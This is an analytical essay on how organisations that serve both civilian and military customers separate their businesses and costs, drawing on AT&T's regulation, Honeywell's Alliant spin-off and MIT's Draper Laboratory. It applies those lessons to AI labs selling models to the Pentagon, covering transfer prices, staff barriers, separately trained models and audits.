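The increase was lasting but occurred only outside telecommunications, probably because AT&T still owned Western Electric and bought most of its equipment from it. A rival that could use telephone patents for free therefore had few potential customers. Keeping the group together for defense projects may thus have held back innovation in telephones. The study does not show how much a breakup in 1956 would have helped.

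### Computer II: a separate subsidiary

By the 1960s telephone companies wanted to sell computer services over their lines. Regulators set telephone prices high enough to cover the recorded cost of telephone service plus a fair return. If a company recorded a computer engineer's salary as a telephone cost, its telephone customers would pay for it. When the government reimburses a defense contractor's costs, the contractor has a similar motive to record commercial costs as defense costs. An AI lab has less opportunity to shift costs onto its subscribers, because they can switch to a rival.

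*Telephone Communications* (1987), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, describes the FCC's early attempt to allocate AT&T's costs among the company's regulated services. AT&T wanted to use incremental cost, while the FCC's staff wanted fully distributed cost and presented seven ways of calculating it. The effort lasted from 1965 to 1981 and produced only an interim manual that divided costs among four broad categories.

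In 1980 the FCC's Computer II decision avoided much of this problem. It distinguished "basic" services, which carry information, from "enhanced" services such as voice mail, which also store or process it. The FCC left enhanced services and equipment on customers' premises, such as telephones, unregulated. But AT&T had to sell both through a separate subsidiary, which could not share telephone operations or marketing with the rest of the company. The subsidiary and the rest of AT&T could share administrative services if the FCC approved the plan for dividing the cost.

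The subsidiary still needed AT&T's telephone network and had to pay the same price as any other customer. That price was public, unlike the transfer price that Google Public Sector pays its parent.

The FCC expected a separate subsidiary to make abuses easier to detect, because each transaction would appear in both companies' books, but it did not expect the separation to remove the motive for cross-subsidy.

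In 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies to settle a second antitrust suit, and they became seven independent regional groups. This was a stronger separation than Computer II required, since AT&T and the local monopolies no longer had the same owners. The regional groups soon started their own unregulated businesses, and the FCC applied a looser version of the subsidiary rule to them.

California's regulator audited one of them, Pacific Telesis, and found that its regulated telephone business had transferred or lent employees to the separate unregulated companies without adequate compensation, supplied them with some services free, and handed over property for less than its market value. Separate accounts are of little use when neither company records a charge for what passes between them. The unregulated companies also benefited from the telephone business's reputation, so the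 auditors proposed that they pay it a royalty.

### Computer III: cost manuals instead of subsidiaries

In May 1986 the FCC decided in Computer III that separate subsidiaries cost the public more than they were worth. It argued that they sacrificed economies of scope. A combined company could send one bill for two services, use the same salespeople, and install voice-mail equipment in telephone exchanges where smaller modern switches had freed space. The FCC cited Custom Calling II, a service that no telephone company had offered while the subsidiary rule was in force.

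Many of the telephone companies' competitors wanted to keep the rule because, they argued, it protected customers better or was at least easier to enforce. Harold Greene, the judge who oversaw the AT&T breakup, also doubted that the FCC could police combined companies.

The cost of a separate subsidiary depends on what the two businesses would otherwise share. The FCC found in the early 1980s that keeping equipment sales separate from telephone service cost little, because combining them saved little. An AI lab could similarly put its military salespeople in a subsidiary at modest cost, but training a second model for that subsidiary would be very expensive.

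The FCC replaced the subsidiaries with joint-cost rules, which it adopted in December 1986. Large telephone companies submitted manuals in 1987 explaining how they would divide their costs, and the new system was due to begin in 1988. The rules set an order of preference:

1. Assign a cost directly if it serves only regulated or only unregulated business.
2. Divide a shared cost by a direct measure of what caused it, such as hours of machine use.
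3. Failing that, use an indirect measure. A company could divide its purchasing department's cost by the number of orders each side placed.
4. Divide whatever is left in proportion to the expenses already assigned directly to each side.

The rule for shared equipment was stricter. A company had to divide the equipment's cost according to the highest share of use it forecast for unregulated services over the equipment's life. Suppose voice mail accounts for 5% of a $10 million switch's use now, and the company expects that share to peak at 30%. The company must charge voice mail $3 million from the start, so telephone customers don't pay for capacity reserved for voice mail's growth. Applied to an AI lab, the rule would charge the defense line for chips the lab bought in the hope of future military orders.

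The FCC had chosen a form of fully distributed cost. The regional companies complained that this method could make them give up a service that covered its incremental cost but not its assigned share of overheads. The Justice Department defined a subsidy-free allocation just as Faulhaber had, but still supported the FCC's method because incremental costs would be hard to identify and telephone customers might otherwise bear all the shared costs.

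The FCC expected a good manual to assign 80% to 90% of costs by some measure of what caused them. AI labs would struggle to match that. Research and development made up 56% of OpenAI's spending in 2025, and much of it went into models that serve every customer. The rule for dividing the costs left over, which the FCC hoped would matter little, would therefore determine most of the allocation.

### Fifteen auditors

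Each large telephone company had to hire an outside accountant every year to confirm that it had followed its manual. The FCC, not the accountant, was responsible for judging whether the manual divided costs sensibly, and it had 15 auditors for the job.

GAO reported in 1987 that the FCC had identified 256 areas to audit at the major companies. The FCC's auditors had only about $32,000 for travel that year, and the agency had proposed cutting three auditors in its latest budget request. GAO concluded that the FCC could not give the public positive assurance that the rules were working. The Justice Department had already warned that without enough auditors the program would become "a sham that deceives rather than protects ratepayers".

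GAO's *Telecommunications* (1993) found that little had improved.

| | 1987 report | 1993 report |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 15 | 14 |
| Areas to audit | 256 | 297 |
| Audits a year | About 16 | About 16 |
| Time needed to cover every area once | 16 years | 18 years |

Even if the auditors looked only at the 183 most important areas, they would audit each one about once every 11 years. The FCC could penalize a company only within five years of a misallocation. With an audit every 18 years, a company could therefore misallocate costs in 13 of those years without risking a penalty.

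The FCC's chief of audits estimated that 46 auditors could cover the most important areas every five years. The auditors would have cost the government little, because the FCC could charge the telephone companies for audits. The FCC repeatedly asked for more auditors, but the White House budget office cut or rejected most of its requests, and none of the staff the FCC did gain were assigned to on-site audits.

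Outside accountants were not an adequate substitute for the FCC's own auditors. The FCC reviewed the accountants' work on 17 audits for 1990 and found problems with 15. Its own auditors visited the companies and found more than $300 million in misallocated costs that the accountants had missed. For comparison, the whole market for unregulated services brought in about $3.5 billion a year.

One company accounted for about $130 million of the errors. For three years its employees did not follow the procedures for dividing their time between regulated and unregulated services. The accountant knew how the company recorded time and thought it complied with the rules. An AI lab whose researchers work on both military and consumer products would depend on the same kind of time records.

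The FCC maintained that its safeguards, taken together, were an effective deterrent. GAO had found no evidence of major misallocations in 11 FCC audit reports from 1984 to 1986, when the subsidiary rule still applied. The later discoveries might mean costs were easier to shift once the companies could combine their businesses. But the FCC audited so few areas in either period that the difference could also be due to chance.

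Outsiders had little opportunity to check for cross-subsidies themselves. The FCC did not release its audit reports, and to protect the companies' commercial secrets, it published only broad totals for unregulated services. A competitor that suspected a cross-subsidy would have had trouble finding enough evidence for a complaint.

A shift in costs can also be hard to notice in a larger business but make a significant difference to a smaller one. GAO cites a Justice Department consultant's hypothetical example of a telephone company that also sells electronic mail. If the company moves about $20 million of the mail service's costs to its telephone business, its regulated costs rise by only 1%, but the cost of electronic mail falls by 7%.

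The imbalance is far greater at an AI lab with a small defense line. If OpenAI had moved $5.5 million of costs from its defense line to its commercial line in 2025, its commercial costs would have risen by less than 0.02%. But $5.5 million equals all its publicly recorded military commitments, so the move could have turned a heavy loss on defense work into an apparent profit.

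## Honeywell and MIT: moving defense work into a new organisation

AT&T's regulator tried separate subsidiaries and accounts, but AT&T still owned both sides. Honeywell and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) went further and gave up ownership of much of their weapons work. Honeywell, best known for thermostats, spun off its munitions business in 1990 as Alliant Techsystems. In 1973, MIT spun off the laboratory that designed guidance systems for the Navy's nuclear missiles as the independent Draper Laboratory.

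Protesters had campaigned against both Honeywell and MIT. They forced MIT to move its defense work into a new organisation, but probably had little influence on Honeywell's decision to do the same. In both cases the weapons work continued under the new organisation.

### The Honeywell Project

Honeywell started making military equipment in 1941, and by the 1960s its products included cluster bombs, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Its military and civilian businesses shared technology. Simley's company history, *Alliant Techsystems, Inc*, reports that research for the Pentagon was almost always useful in commercial projects too. Switches from vending machines were also used in tanks and guided missiles.

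The Honeywell Project was a campaign against this work. 25 people attended its first meeting in December 1968, according to the St. Louis Park Historical Society's *The Honeywell Project*. Its founder, Marv Davidov, carried a deactivated, softball-sized bomb to show people what the company made. *April 28, 1970* (Ivins, 1970) covers a protest where the radical Jerry Rubin joined Davidov. A former organizer told Waging Nonviolence (2025) that the group held teach-ins in churches, community centers and colleges. In 1983, after Honeywell's work on the Pershing II nuclear missile had brought in new supporters, police arrested about 150 people at a single demonstration (Dragseth, *Why did high-tech giant Honeywell trigger a decades-long public protest?*).

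The campaigners wanted Honeywell to convert its weapons factories to peaceful work, not sell them. They repeated the demand at the company's annual meeting in April 1986. Schroeder (1986), in *Honeywell annual meeting takes place, Marv Davidov and other protestors speak*, reported a Honeywell spokesman's reply that 18 years of protest had not affected the company's business decisions. The campaigners' group, the Honeywell Project, had predicted in a leaflet from the early 1970s that war profiteers would never give up their profits voluntarily.

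### Why Honeywell gave up munitions

In 1986 Honeywell was still expanding in defense. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that it was buying Sperry Aerospace for $1.02 billion and planned to concentrate on aerospace, defense electronics and automation. But its defense businesses had very large losses in 1986 and 1988, which Simley attributes to cost overruns. Honeywell then looked for buyers for four defense units with 3,500 employees and 1987 sales of $430 million, according to Tech Monitor.

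In 1989 the company announced that it would reduce its dependence on weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Honeywell Steers Course Away From Weapons* described the plan as partly a response to an investor group that had threatened to seek control of Honeywell unless managers raised the share price. The article did not mention the protests. Honeywell promised to buy back 10 million shares for about $850 million, increase its dividend and cut 4,000 jobs, and its shares rose 4.5% that day. Defense and marine work made up about a fifth of sales. Honeywell expected the defense industry to stop growing, though its chief executive, James Renier, called the weapons businesses "solid and profitable".

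The takeover threat best explains the timing, and the losses and poor prospects explain why Honeywell chose to shed weapons instead of thermostats. Protest is a weaker explanation, because it had gone on for two decades without this result, and the first units Honeywell tried to sell worked on products such as training systems and communications, not cluster bombs. Morton Thiokol made a similar move in July 1989, separating its commercial and aerospace businesses partly because investors thought aerospace was holding down the share price, according to GAO's *Morton Thiokol* (1990).

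Honeywell had an obvious reason to deny that protesters influenced it, so its 1986 statement does not settle whether they did. Managers may have been glad to lose a business that drew demonstrators. Renier also asked the new company not to use Honeywell's name. That would have helped Honeywell distance itself from the bombs, but companies often protect their names when they give up a business.

### What moved to Alliant

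Honeywell hoped to sell the munitions business to another defense contractor. When nobody made an acceptable offer, it spun the business off as a new company, Alliant, and gave its shareholders one Alliant share for every four Honeywell shares. The two companies began with the same owners, but shareholders could then sell one stock and keep the other.

Honeywell transferred its Defense and Marine Systems Business, Test Instruments Division and Signal Analysis Center to Alliant Techsystems, according to Alliant's 1998 annual filing. The Signal Analysis Center was one of the four units Honeywell had tried to sell earlier. Alliant started with 8,300 employees and was the Pentagon's 17th-largest contractor. Its chairman, Toby Warson, had run Honeywell's British subsidiary.

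The new company also started with debt. Simley lists a $165 million loan from Honeywell and a $60 million dividend that Alliant paid to Honeywell. The dividend was more than the $53.8 million the businesses earned in 1989, on sales of $1.14 billion.

Honeywell left the munitions business but kept its aerospace business, which sold equipment to both airlines and armed forces. The government required Honeywell and AlliedSignal to sell some operations as a condition of their 1999 merger. The Department of Justice said the merger would otherwise probably have raised the price of advanced avionics for commercial, space and defense customers.

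### MIT bans work on operational weapons

At MIT, much of the pressure came from the university's own students and faculty. The engineer Charles Stark Draper had founded its Instrumentation Laboratory in the 1930s, and by the late 1960s the laboratory was designing guidance systems for both the Apollo spacecraft and the Navy's nuclear missiles. According to the laboratory's own history, *Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998), the engineers took Apollo's inertial measurement unit from the Polaris missile with only minor changes. NASA's Moon program thus benefited from work the Navy had already paid for.

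On March 4, 1969, students and faculty stopped research to protest MIT's military work. They objected especially to the Poseidon missile, which could carry several warheads aimed at different targets. In April the activists asked MIT's president, Howard Johnson, for a moratorium on weapons research. Johnson refused and appointed a panel under William Pounds, dean of the management school.

The Pounds panel recommended that MIT keep its two big defense laboratories, the Instrumentation Laboratory and Lincoln Laboratory, but balance their military work with more civilian research. It also wanted less secrecy and a standing committee to advise on reducing weapons research. Many of the student activists also preferred redirecting the laboratories to separating them from MIT.

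The executive committee of MIT's governing body then adopted a stricter rule. MIT should take on no new work designing systems "intended for operational deployment as military weapons", though it could still advance technology that had defense uses. Johnson gave the laboratories the 1969–70 academic year to show that they could operate under the rule.

MIT did not have the money to redirect the laboratories. Johnson told the faculty that he was unsure whether enough civilian funding existed, and that without it MIT might have to cut its ties with the laboratories completely, The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported. Draper had no objection to a laboratory for urban problems but asked "why tear down what we've already built up?" He also predicted that researchers would leave if civilian money fell short, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research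 Policy* (1969). Draper told the *New York Times* "I was fired," although the Crimson described his departure as director as a retirement.

During the trial year, doubts about the new rule delayed the laboratory's proposal to design guidance for the Navy's next missile, Trident. In May 1970 Johnson announced that Lincoln's programs complied with the rule and the Instrumentation Laboratory's did not. MIT would give up the laboratory, which it had by then renamed after Draper.

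### What the Draper Laboratory was worth to MIT

The divestment took three years, partly because MIT had money at stake. The laboratory spent $46 million in 1970–71 and had 1,714 people, including students, according to MIT's *Report of the President for the Academic Year 1970-1971* (1972). Lincoln spent $59 million, and sponsored research on campus came to $62 million. The two laboratories therefore accounted for almost two-thirds of MIT's research spending.

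The Draper Laboratory's sponsors paid its direct costs and a proportionate share of MIT's overheads. If some of those overheads would have remained without the laboratory, its military and space contracts more than covered its incremental cost, in Faulhaber's terms, and were helping to pay for the rest of the university. If a tenth of the $46 million had gone to such overheads, MIT would have had to find $4.6 million a year elsewhere without the laboratory. It was already using $4.9 million of unrestricted funds to cover the gap between its revenues and expenses.

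The board that managed the separation therefore set three conditions. The laboratory needed a future that its staff and sponsors would accept, MIT had to avoid "a potentially critical financial impact", and the process had to be reasonably quick. The board considered employee ownership and a sale to a large defense contractor before choosing an independent non-profit corporation.

There was little property to divide. The board thought the laboratory's value lay in its people and their ideas, and considered its buildings, equipment and patents insignificant by comparison. The most delicate task was transferring the government's contracts from MIT to the new corporation. The staff kept their benefits.

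### Why MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory

The Draper Laboratory's engineers designed complete guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles, built prototypes, helped manufacturers produce the systems and supported them after deployment. Lincoln Laboratory mainly did research on communications, radar and electronics, a difference that mattered under MIT's rule.

Lincoln was still largely a military laboratory. One of its main programs, funded by the Air Force, the Army and the Pentagon's research agency, used radar to learn how to tell an incoming warhead from decoys. The laboratory had begun to attract civilian sponsors, and its air traffic control staff grew from 10 to 28 in a year, but its director called civilian-sponsored programs a small fraction of the total. MIT judged work by how close it came to a deployed weapon, not by who paid for it.

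The rule also let MIT keep the laboratory with the larger budget, but that does not show that money decided the outcome. Some MIT officials worried about the cost of losing the Draper Laboratory too, and tried to reverse the decision. Lincoln may also have been easier to keep because it was in Lexington, while the Draper Laboratory occupied fourteen buildings in Cambridge, where protesters could gather outside.

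### The weapons work continued

Staff numbers show how the two new organisations fared.

| | Around the separation | Low point | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliant | 8,300 (1990) | About 4,000 (1993) | 18,000 (2011) |
| Draper Laboratory | 1,714 (1971) | 1,104 (1995) | 2,000 (2023) |

Both organisations cut staff heavily as US defense spending fell around the end of the Cold War, but neither separation had that effect by itself. The Draper Laboratory grew through the 1970s and had slightly more than 2,000 employees in 1988. Alliant cut 800 administrative jobs soon after the spin-off to remove duplication, not to make fewer weapons.

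Alliant also kept making cluster bombs. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* in a later antitrust case says the Air Force hired Honeywell in the 1980s as a second supplier of the Combined Effects Munition, a 1,000-pound cluster bomb. The division that made it became part of Alliant. US forces used the bomb extensively in the Gulf War, which began months after the spin-off.

The Draper Laboratory designed the guidance system for the Trident missile, which the Navy deployed in 1979, and helped design the one for the Air Force's MX, which could carry up to ten warheads. The laboratory's history describes it as "free to pursue" its long-standing missile work after the divestment. MIT's committee no longer reviewed the laboratory's proposals, so the separation removed a restraint on the kind of work the protesters most wanted to stop.

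Alliant later grew well beyond its original business. By 2011 it had revenue of $4.8 billion, 68% of it from the US government, according to the Star Tribune's *Alliant Techsystems Inc* (2011). In 2015 it spun off its sporting ammunition business and merged the rest with a space company, on the grounds that the two businesses served very different markets, the Star Tribune reported.

### The parents stayed in defense

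MIT still runs Lincoln Laboratory for the Pentagon. The lab had a staff of 4,500 and a budget of $1 billion in fiscal 2024, according to *MIT Lincoln Laboratory* on Kris Yotam's wiki. That budget is about twice what the lab spent in 1970–71, after adjusting for inflation. MIT gave up designing operational weapons, but it now does more military research than it did then.

Honeywell kept selling aerospace equipment to armed forces, and in 2017 a subsidiary took over management of Sandia, the nuclear weapons laboratory AT&T once ran. Honeywell later decided to split up again. Forecast International's *Honeywell to Split Into Three Independent Companies in Major Restructuring Move* (2025) links the decision to Elliott Management, an investment firm that had bought a $5 billion stake. Honeywell planned to make its aerospace business, with annual sales of about $15 billion, a separate company by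 the second half of 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Honeywell outlines new business structure ahead of aerospace and materials spin-offs* describes a company that would serve commercial aviation, defense and space. The split would move most of Honeywell's defense work out of the parent company but keep civilian and military aviation together.

### What outsiders could check

Alliant's separation was easy to verify because it had its own listed shares and published its own accounts. Readers could see what the munitions business earned and spent without having to divide Honeywell's overheads. Economists who use the stand-alone cost test usually have to imagine a firm like this. But Alliant cut its management layers from 14 to seven in its first year or so, which changed its costs, so its accounts did not show what the business had cost inside Honeywell.

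The accounts also showed the remaining financial ties. Honeywell, the former parent, had lent Alliant money, so it had an interest in Alliant's success until Alliant repaid the loan. But Honeywell no longer had to cover the business's losses.

The Draper Laboratory had its own board and government contracts, which an outsider could confirm. But its people remained closely connected to MIT. Staff could still use MIT's libraries, medical department and athletic facilities. Under an agreement made at the divestment, MIT graduate students did research for their degrees at the laboratory, and 725 earned degrees this way in the first 25 years. The laboratory also paid for research on university campuses, spending more than $2 million in fiscal 1997, part of it at MIT. In 1983, MIT's president publicly opposed a Cambridge ballot proposal that could have ended the laboratory's missile work in the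 city. Voters rejected it by 60% to 40%.

MIT and the laboratory were completely separate in ownership, but MIT students often still helped the laboratory, which designed missiles, with its research. An outsider who looked only at ownership would have missed this connection.

### Does moving the work change anything?

The argument against this kind of separation is that it transfers responsibility for the work but doesn't stop it. Largely the same people kept designing missiles and making bombs, and the armed forces kept buying them. Dragseth concludes that the Honeywell Project never really met its goal. Its members seem to have agreed, because they renamed their campaign AlliantAction and continued until Alliant moved its headquarters to the Washington area in 2011. Protesters also demonstrated outside the Draper Laboratory for years after it left MIT.

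Moving defense work into a separate organisation can even make the work harder to influence. A university has students and faculty who can object, and a thermostat maker has customers who may object to cluster bombs. A company that mainly sells weapons answers to fewer people who might want it to stop.

Defenders can reply that the alternatives might not have reduced the work either. Aerojet, which had developed the cluster bomb, also supplied it to the Air Force, so the Air Force could have kept buying it if Honeywell had closed its production line. Converting the Draper Laboratory to civilian research would have required money that Johnson doubted MIT could find. Even if the work was going to continue anyway, it matters who had to pay for it and take part in it.

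Separation changed who bore the defense losses. Honeywell's other businesses and its shareholders had to absorb those of 1986 and 1988. When Alliant posted a $90 million loss in January 1993, its own shareholders bore it, and the company announced plans to cut about 30% of its workforce. Someone who bought a Honeywell thermostat that year no longer helped support a company that made cluster bombs, but still supported one that sold equipment to armed forces.

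Investors and new recruits could also now choose one organisation and avoid the other. Existing employees gained less, because those who worked on munitions moved to Alliant with the business and could avoid the work only by finding another job. But other employees who objected to munitions could stay at Honeywell without contributing to them. Google's engineers don't have that choice while they and the military share a model.

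An AI company would find it harder to offer that choice by spinning off its defense business. When the Draper Laboratory's people left MIT, they took most of what mattered with them. A new defense company would need a frontier model, and a single copy would soon be out of date. If it licensed each new version from its former parent, the parent's engineers would still improve the military's model, and military money would still help pay for the parent's research. The new company could avoid both ties by training its own model, at enormous cost, or by adapting one that anyone can download.

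## What an outsider could verify: disclosures and forms of separation compared

Alliant's separation from Honeywell was easy to check because both companies published accounts. Most organisations that serve both civilian and military customers have published much less. The table compares the cases.

| Case | Direction of the money | What the lines share | Form of separation | Who could check | How it held or failed |
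|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Investors cover the losses | Model, safety staff | Legal entity without published accounts | The company and, in part, the Pentagon | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Customers cover nearly all costs, investors the rest | Model family | Special models, limits in the contract | Courts, from the company's own declarations | A military dispute threatened commercial sales |
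| Google | Other profits probably cover cheap licences | Gemini, data centers | Subsidiary with its own board | The company | The parent dropped its weapons pledge for both |
| SpaceX | Unclear | Rockets, satellite factory | Segments that mix customers | Investors, for the federal total only | No defense profit can be calculated |
| Meta and Anduril | Advertising pays for headset research | Headset technology | Two companies and a private contract | The two companies | Price unknown |
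| Boeing | Military to airliners, amount unknown | Prototype, factory, research | Cost rules for contracts | Government auditors, WTO panels | The WTO never ruled on procurement contracts |
| AT&T and Sandia | No fee or profit | Managers, patents | Separate corporation | Anyone with the contract | Held for money, not for know-how |
| Telephone companies | Some costs moved to telephone customers | Network, staff | Subsidiaries, then cost manuals | 15 federal auditors | Accountants missed over $300 million |
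| Honeywell and Alliant | A loan and a dividend at the start | Little after 1990 | Spin-off | Any investor | Held, and bomb production continued |
| MIT and Draper | The laboratory helped pay MIT's overheads until 1973 | Students, research | Independent non-profit | Anyone, for ownership | Held for ownership, not for students |

The arrangements at Sandia, Alliant and Draper held because each depended on a simple fact that a contract or ownership record could confirm. People and know-how still moved between the two sides at Sandia and Draper because the terms of the separation allowed it.

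### Four claims behind "we keep them separate"

A lab that says it keeps its commercial and defense businesses separate could be making any of four claims, and one could be true even if the others are false.

A lab's claim that its consumer and defense businesses are separate might mean that subscriptions do not fund military work. To verify this in Faulhaber's sense, an auditor would have to confirm that the defense line's revenue covers its incremental cost, and that the same holds for the defense line combined with any other products that share a cost with it. A shortfall would disprove the claim at a company that breaks even. At a company that loses money, a critic would also have to show that commercial customers pay more than their stand-alone cost, since investors may be covering the shortfall. Many subscribers would want a stricter promise that none of their money helps build what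 the army uses, but a lab that sells both groups the same model cannot truthfully promise that.

A claim that data does not cross between consumer and defense work has to specify a direction. A complete record of the public model's training data would show whether any of it came from the military. One Pentagon dataset in that record would disprove the claim that none did, and so would a public model that repeated restricted text. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024), a paper on military uses of commercial models, points out that attackers can extract training data from a model just by querying it. But a failed attempt to extract restricted text is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on any.

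Data has probably already moved in the other direction, from consumer products to defense work. The *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research center that scores AI developers' disclosures, quotes Anthropic as saying it trained Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 partly on data from users who had opted in. If Anthropic built Claude Gov from these models or from others trained the same way, data from opted-in users helped train a model for national security agencies.

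The lab might instead claim that military needs do not shape the public model. Dated training plans and the tests the lab used to choose between versions could support that claim. A decision to change the model because of a military test would disprove it. The 2025 prototype agreements allow the Pentagon to brief all four labs on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies", according to documents The Intercept obtained. The briefings were therefore meant partly to influence the labs' technology, though the documents don't show that any public model changed.

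Finally, a lab might claim that the two lines do not share staff. An outsider could confirm this from payroll records, time sheets and logs of who can access which systems, and a single engineer who regularly works on both lines would disprove it. OpenAI could hardly make this claim, since it has promised that safety researchers with clearances will stay involved in its classified work. Google could make it about some of its subsidiary's salespeople, but not about the engineers who train Gemini.

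### Separate books and a price for the model

Separate books are the cheapest form of separation. The company records the defense line's revenue and costs apart from the rest of its accounts and charges the line a transfer price for using the model. As with Google Public Sector, whoever sets that price largely decides whether the line shows a profit.

A public price, like the one AT&T's subsidiary had to pay for telephone service, would remove much of that freedom. AI labs already publish prices for ordinary customers. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, lists the Sonnet 5.5 model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If Anthropic charged its own defense line those prices, an auditor would only have to confirm how many tokens the line used. For a billion input tokens and a billion output tokens per day, the line would pay $12,000 a day, or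 about $4.4 million a year.

A price list does not show the discounts that large customers negotiate, and a model that only the military can buy has no public price. The company would have to record the extra training for such a model as a cost of the defense line.

### Barriers between people

Barriers between employees are harder to maintain than separate books, but the US government already supervises two kinds.

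Government procurement rules on organisational conflicts of interest cover contractors whose other business might bias their work or give them an unfair advantage. These conflicts take three forms. A company might help write the requirements for a contract it later bids on. It might learn a competitor's secrets or the government's plans through one contract and use them to win another. Or it might have to evaluate its own products.

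A firewall can prevent unfair access to information. The company assigns different people to the two jobs, restricts access to their files and has them sign confidentiality agreements. A firewall usually does not help when a company evaluates its own products, because the whole company profits from a favorable evaluation, whichever employee writes it. GAO, which decides protests against federal contract awards, has taken this view repeatedly.

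The labs' prototype agreements raise some of the same problems. The four companies advise the Pentagon on its strategy for adopting AI while also selling AI to it. They also forecast the risks of their own future models. Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this self-reporting is a conflict of interest. The ordinary conflict-of-interest rules are part of the general procurement regulation, so they do not automatically apply to the Other Transaction agreements the labs signed.

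Bid protests make the conflict-of-interest rules easier to enforce. A losing bidder that suspects a firewall has let information through has a motive to complain and a place to do it, while chatbot subscribers have neither.

The rules for foreign-owned contractors are stricter. A US company needs a facility clearance to do classified work. If a foreign owner could influence the company, the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency requires an agreement limiting the owner's control. BAE Systems, Inc., the US subsidiary of a British arms manufacturer, works under a special security agreement. The parent may have representatives on the board, but US citizens with clearances and no previous ties to the parent must outnumber them. Under a stricter proxy agreement, government-approved US citizens vote the parent's shares, and the parent decides only a few matters, such as whether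 to sell the business.

These companies also need approved plans for their electronic communications with the parent and for any services the two share. They keep records of contacts with the parent and report to the agency every year. A lab could use the same measures to separate its defense staff from its consumer staff, and the list of shared services would be a good place to start identifying shared costs.

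These barriers protect secrets and limit control, but they do not stop money from moving across them. A foreign parent, for example, can still collect dividends. The agency's inspection findings are also not public. A lab with excellent barriers could therefore lose money on every military contract without a subscriber finding out.

### A subsidiary with its own board and auditor

A subsidiary can publish its own audited accounts, including what it pays its parent. Google Public Sector has a board but publishes no accounts. Auditors would confirm the payments but might not check whether the price was fair.

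If the parent charges the subsidiary too little for its model, the subsidiary's board might not question the price either. Under the law of Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate, the directors of a solvent, wholly owned subsidiary should manage it for the parent's benefit, so a loyal director has no reason to object.

The foreign-ownership agreements solve a similar problem by giving outside directors duties to the government. A lab could voluntarily appoint outside directors to its defense subsidiary and require their approval for the transfer price and every loan of staff. If those directors published a short report each year, outsiders could hold them responsible for the figures. The parent could later drop the arrangement, as Google dropped its weapons pledge, unless it had signed a contract that someone else could enforce.

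### A separately trained model

In 2024, Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, and Whittaker of Signal, the messaging service, proposed a much deeper separation. They argued that it "may be necessary to insulate military AI systems and personal data" from commercial models.

Their reasons concern security, not cross-subsidy. Developers train commercial models on enormous collections of web pages, where an attacker can plant harmful examples. Workers who rate a model's answers could also introduce flaws, deliberately or by accident. Military systems normally require traceability, a record of where every part came from, which nobody can supply for a commercial model. The models also absorb personal information, which could help an adversary identify and target people.

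Khlaaf and colleagues would not count a military model as insulated if a lab made it by further training a commercial one, because the military would still not know everything that went into the original. Their proposal is tentative, and they ask governments to find out whether a military can build its own models without commercial sources. They also concede that such models would still make mistakes and that attackers could still extract their training data.

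To illustrate the price with the invented firm, suppose the military could adapt a downloadable model for 2, train a small one from scratch for 10, or train one as good as the commercial model for 100. Its other costs stay at 5.

| The military's model | Cost of the defense line | Cost of both lines together |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the commercial model | 5, plus any share of training | 145 |
| Adapts a downloadable model | 7 | 147 |
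| Trains a small model | 15 | 155 |
| Trains an equally good model | 105 | 245 |

A model of equal quality would cost the military 13 times the 8 it now pays. Commercial customers would pay slightly more, because the military would no longer contribute 3 to shared training. Adapting a downloadable model would cost the military less than the present arrangement, but it would meet the demand for traceability only if the original developer could document the training. The model also might not be good enough.

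OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for research and development in 2025. That is 53 times the ceiling on OpenAI's prototype agreement with the Pentagon, but only about 1% of the nearly trillion-dollar military budget. To fund work on that scale, the Pentagon would have to pay again for each new generation of models, and it would need engineers and chips that the labs are already competing for.

The Pentagon insists on commercial frontier models from several suppliers rather than insulating defense work from commercial products. Emil Michael told reporters in September 2026 that a single model might not keep up with the frontier and that the leader changes every month, "maybe every week", Vincent reported. A military that trained one model of its own would be choosing to take that risk.

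Michael's argument is convincing for office work and software, where an old model wastes time, but less so for choosing targets, where a hidden flaw could kill people and a few months' lag may matter less. The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic was partly about traceability, since Michael feared that the company could change the model's weights. Buying from several labs makes it easier to drop one of them but gives the military no better record of how any of the models was developed. A reasonable compromise would keep only the models closest to the use of force separate from consumer models. Most military users would still share a model with the public, and claims about the money and staff behind that model would be no easier to check.

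### Selling the defense line

A sale or spin-off would fully separate ownership. It would also give better evidence of the model's price, because a new defense company licensing the model from its former parent would have opposing interests in setting the fee. US rules generally require listed companies to file contracts on which their business substantially depends, though they can black out some terms. If the new company were listed, investors could see that the license existed and perhaps what it cost. But the parent's engineers would still be improving the model the military uses.

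### Palantir's two segments

Palantir, the contractor behind the Maven system, divides its accounts into government and commercial segments. In 2025 the government segment had revenue of about $2.4 billion and the commercial segment about $2.1 billion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish such a split.

Palantir's government segment includes civilian agencies and foreign governments as well as defense, so a health service and an army can appear in the same total. Palantir also reports a profit figure for each segment, called contribution, which subtracts the cost of delivering and selling the software but not research, administration or share-based pay.

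Leaving out shared research is right for the incremental cost test. But the figure also leaves out research that only military customers need, which makes the government segment look more profitable than it is. The omission would matter far more at a lab, because labs spend more of their revenue on research. Palantir spent about 18 cents on research and development for every dollar of revenue in 2024, while OpenAI spent $1.47 in 2025. If OpenAI copied Palantir's format, readers would learn the size of the defense line and whether it covered its running costs, but not how much of its research spending, the company's largest expense, went to each line.

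### What an auditor could sign

An ordinary audit would not catch a subsidized defense line. Auditors look for errors large enough to matter to investors, and a common rule of thumb sets that threshold at 0.5% to 1% of revenue for a company without profits. For OpenAI in 2025, 0.5% was $65 million, about 12 times its publicly recorded military commitments. The company could assign all of those commitments to the wrong business line without affecting the auditor's opinion.

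The auditor would therefore need a separate statement for the defense line, with a much lower threshold for errors. The statement should list the line's revenue, the costs that would disappear without it, the main shared costs, and the rule for dividing them. The auditor could test the time records and computing logs behind the figures.

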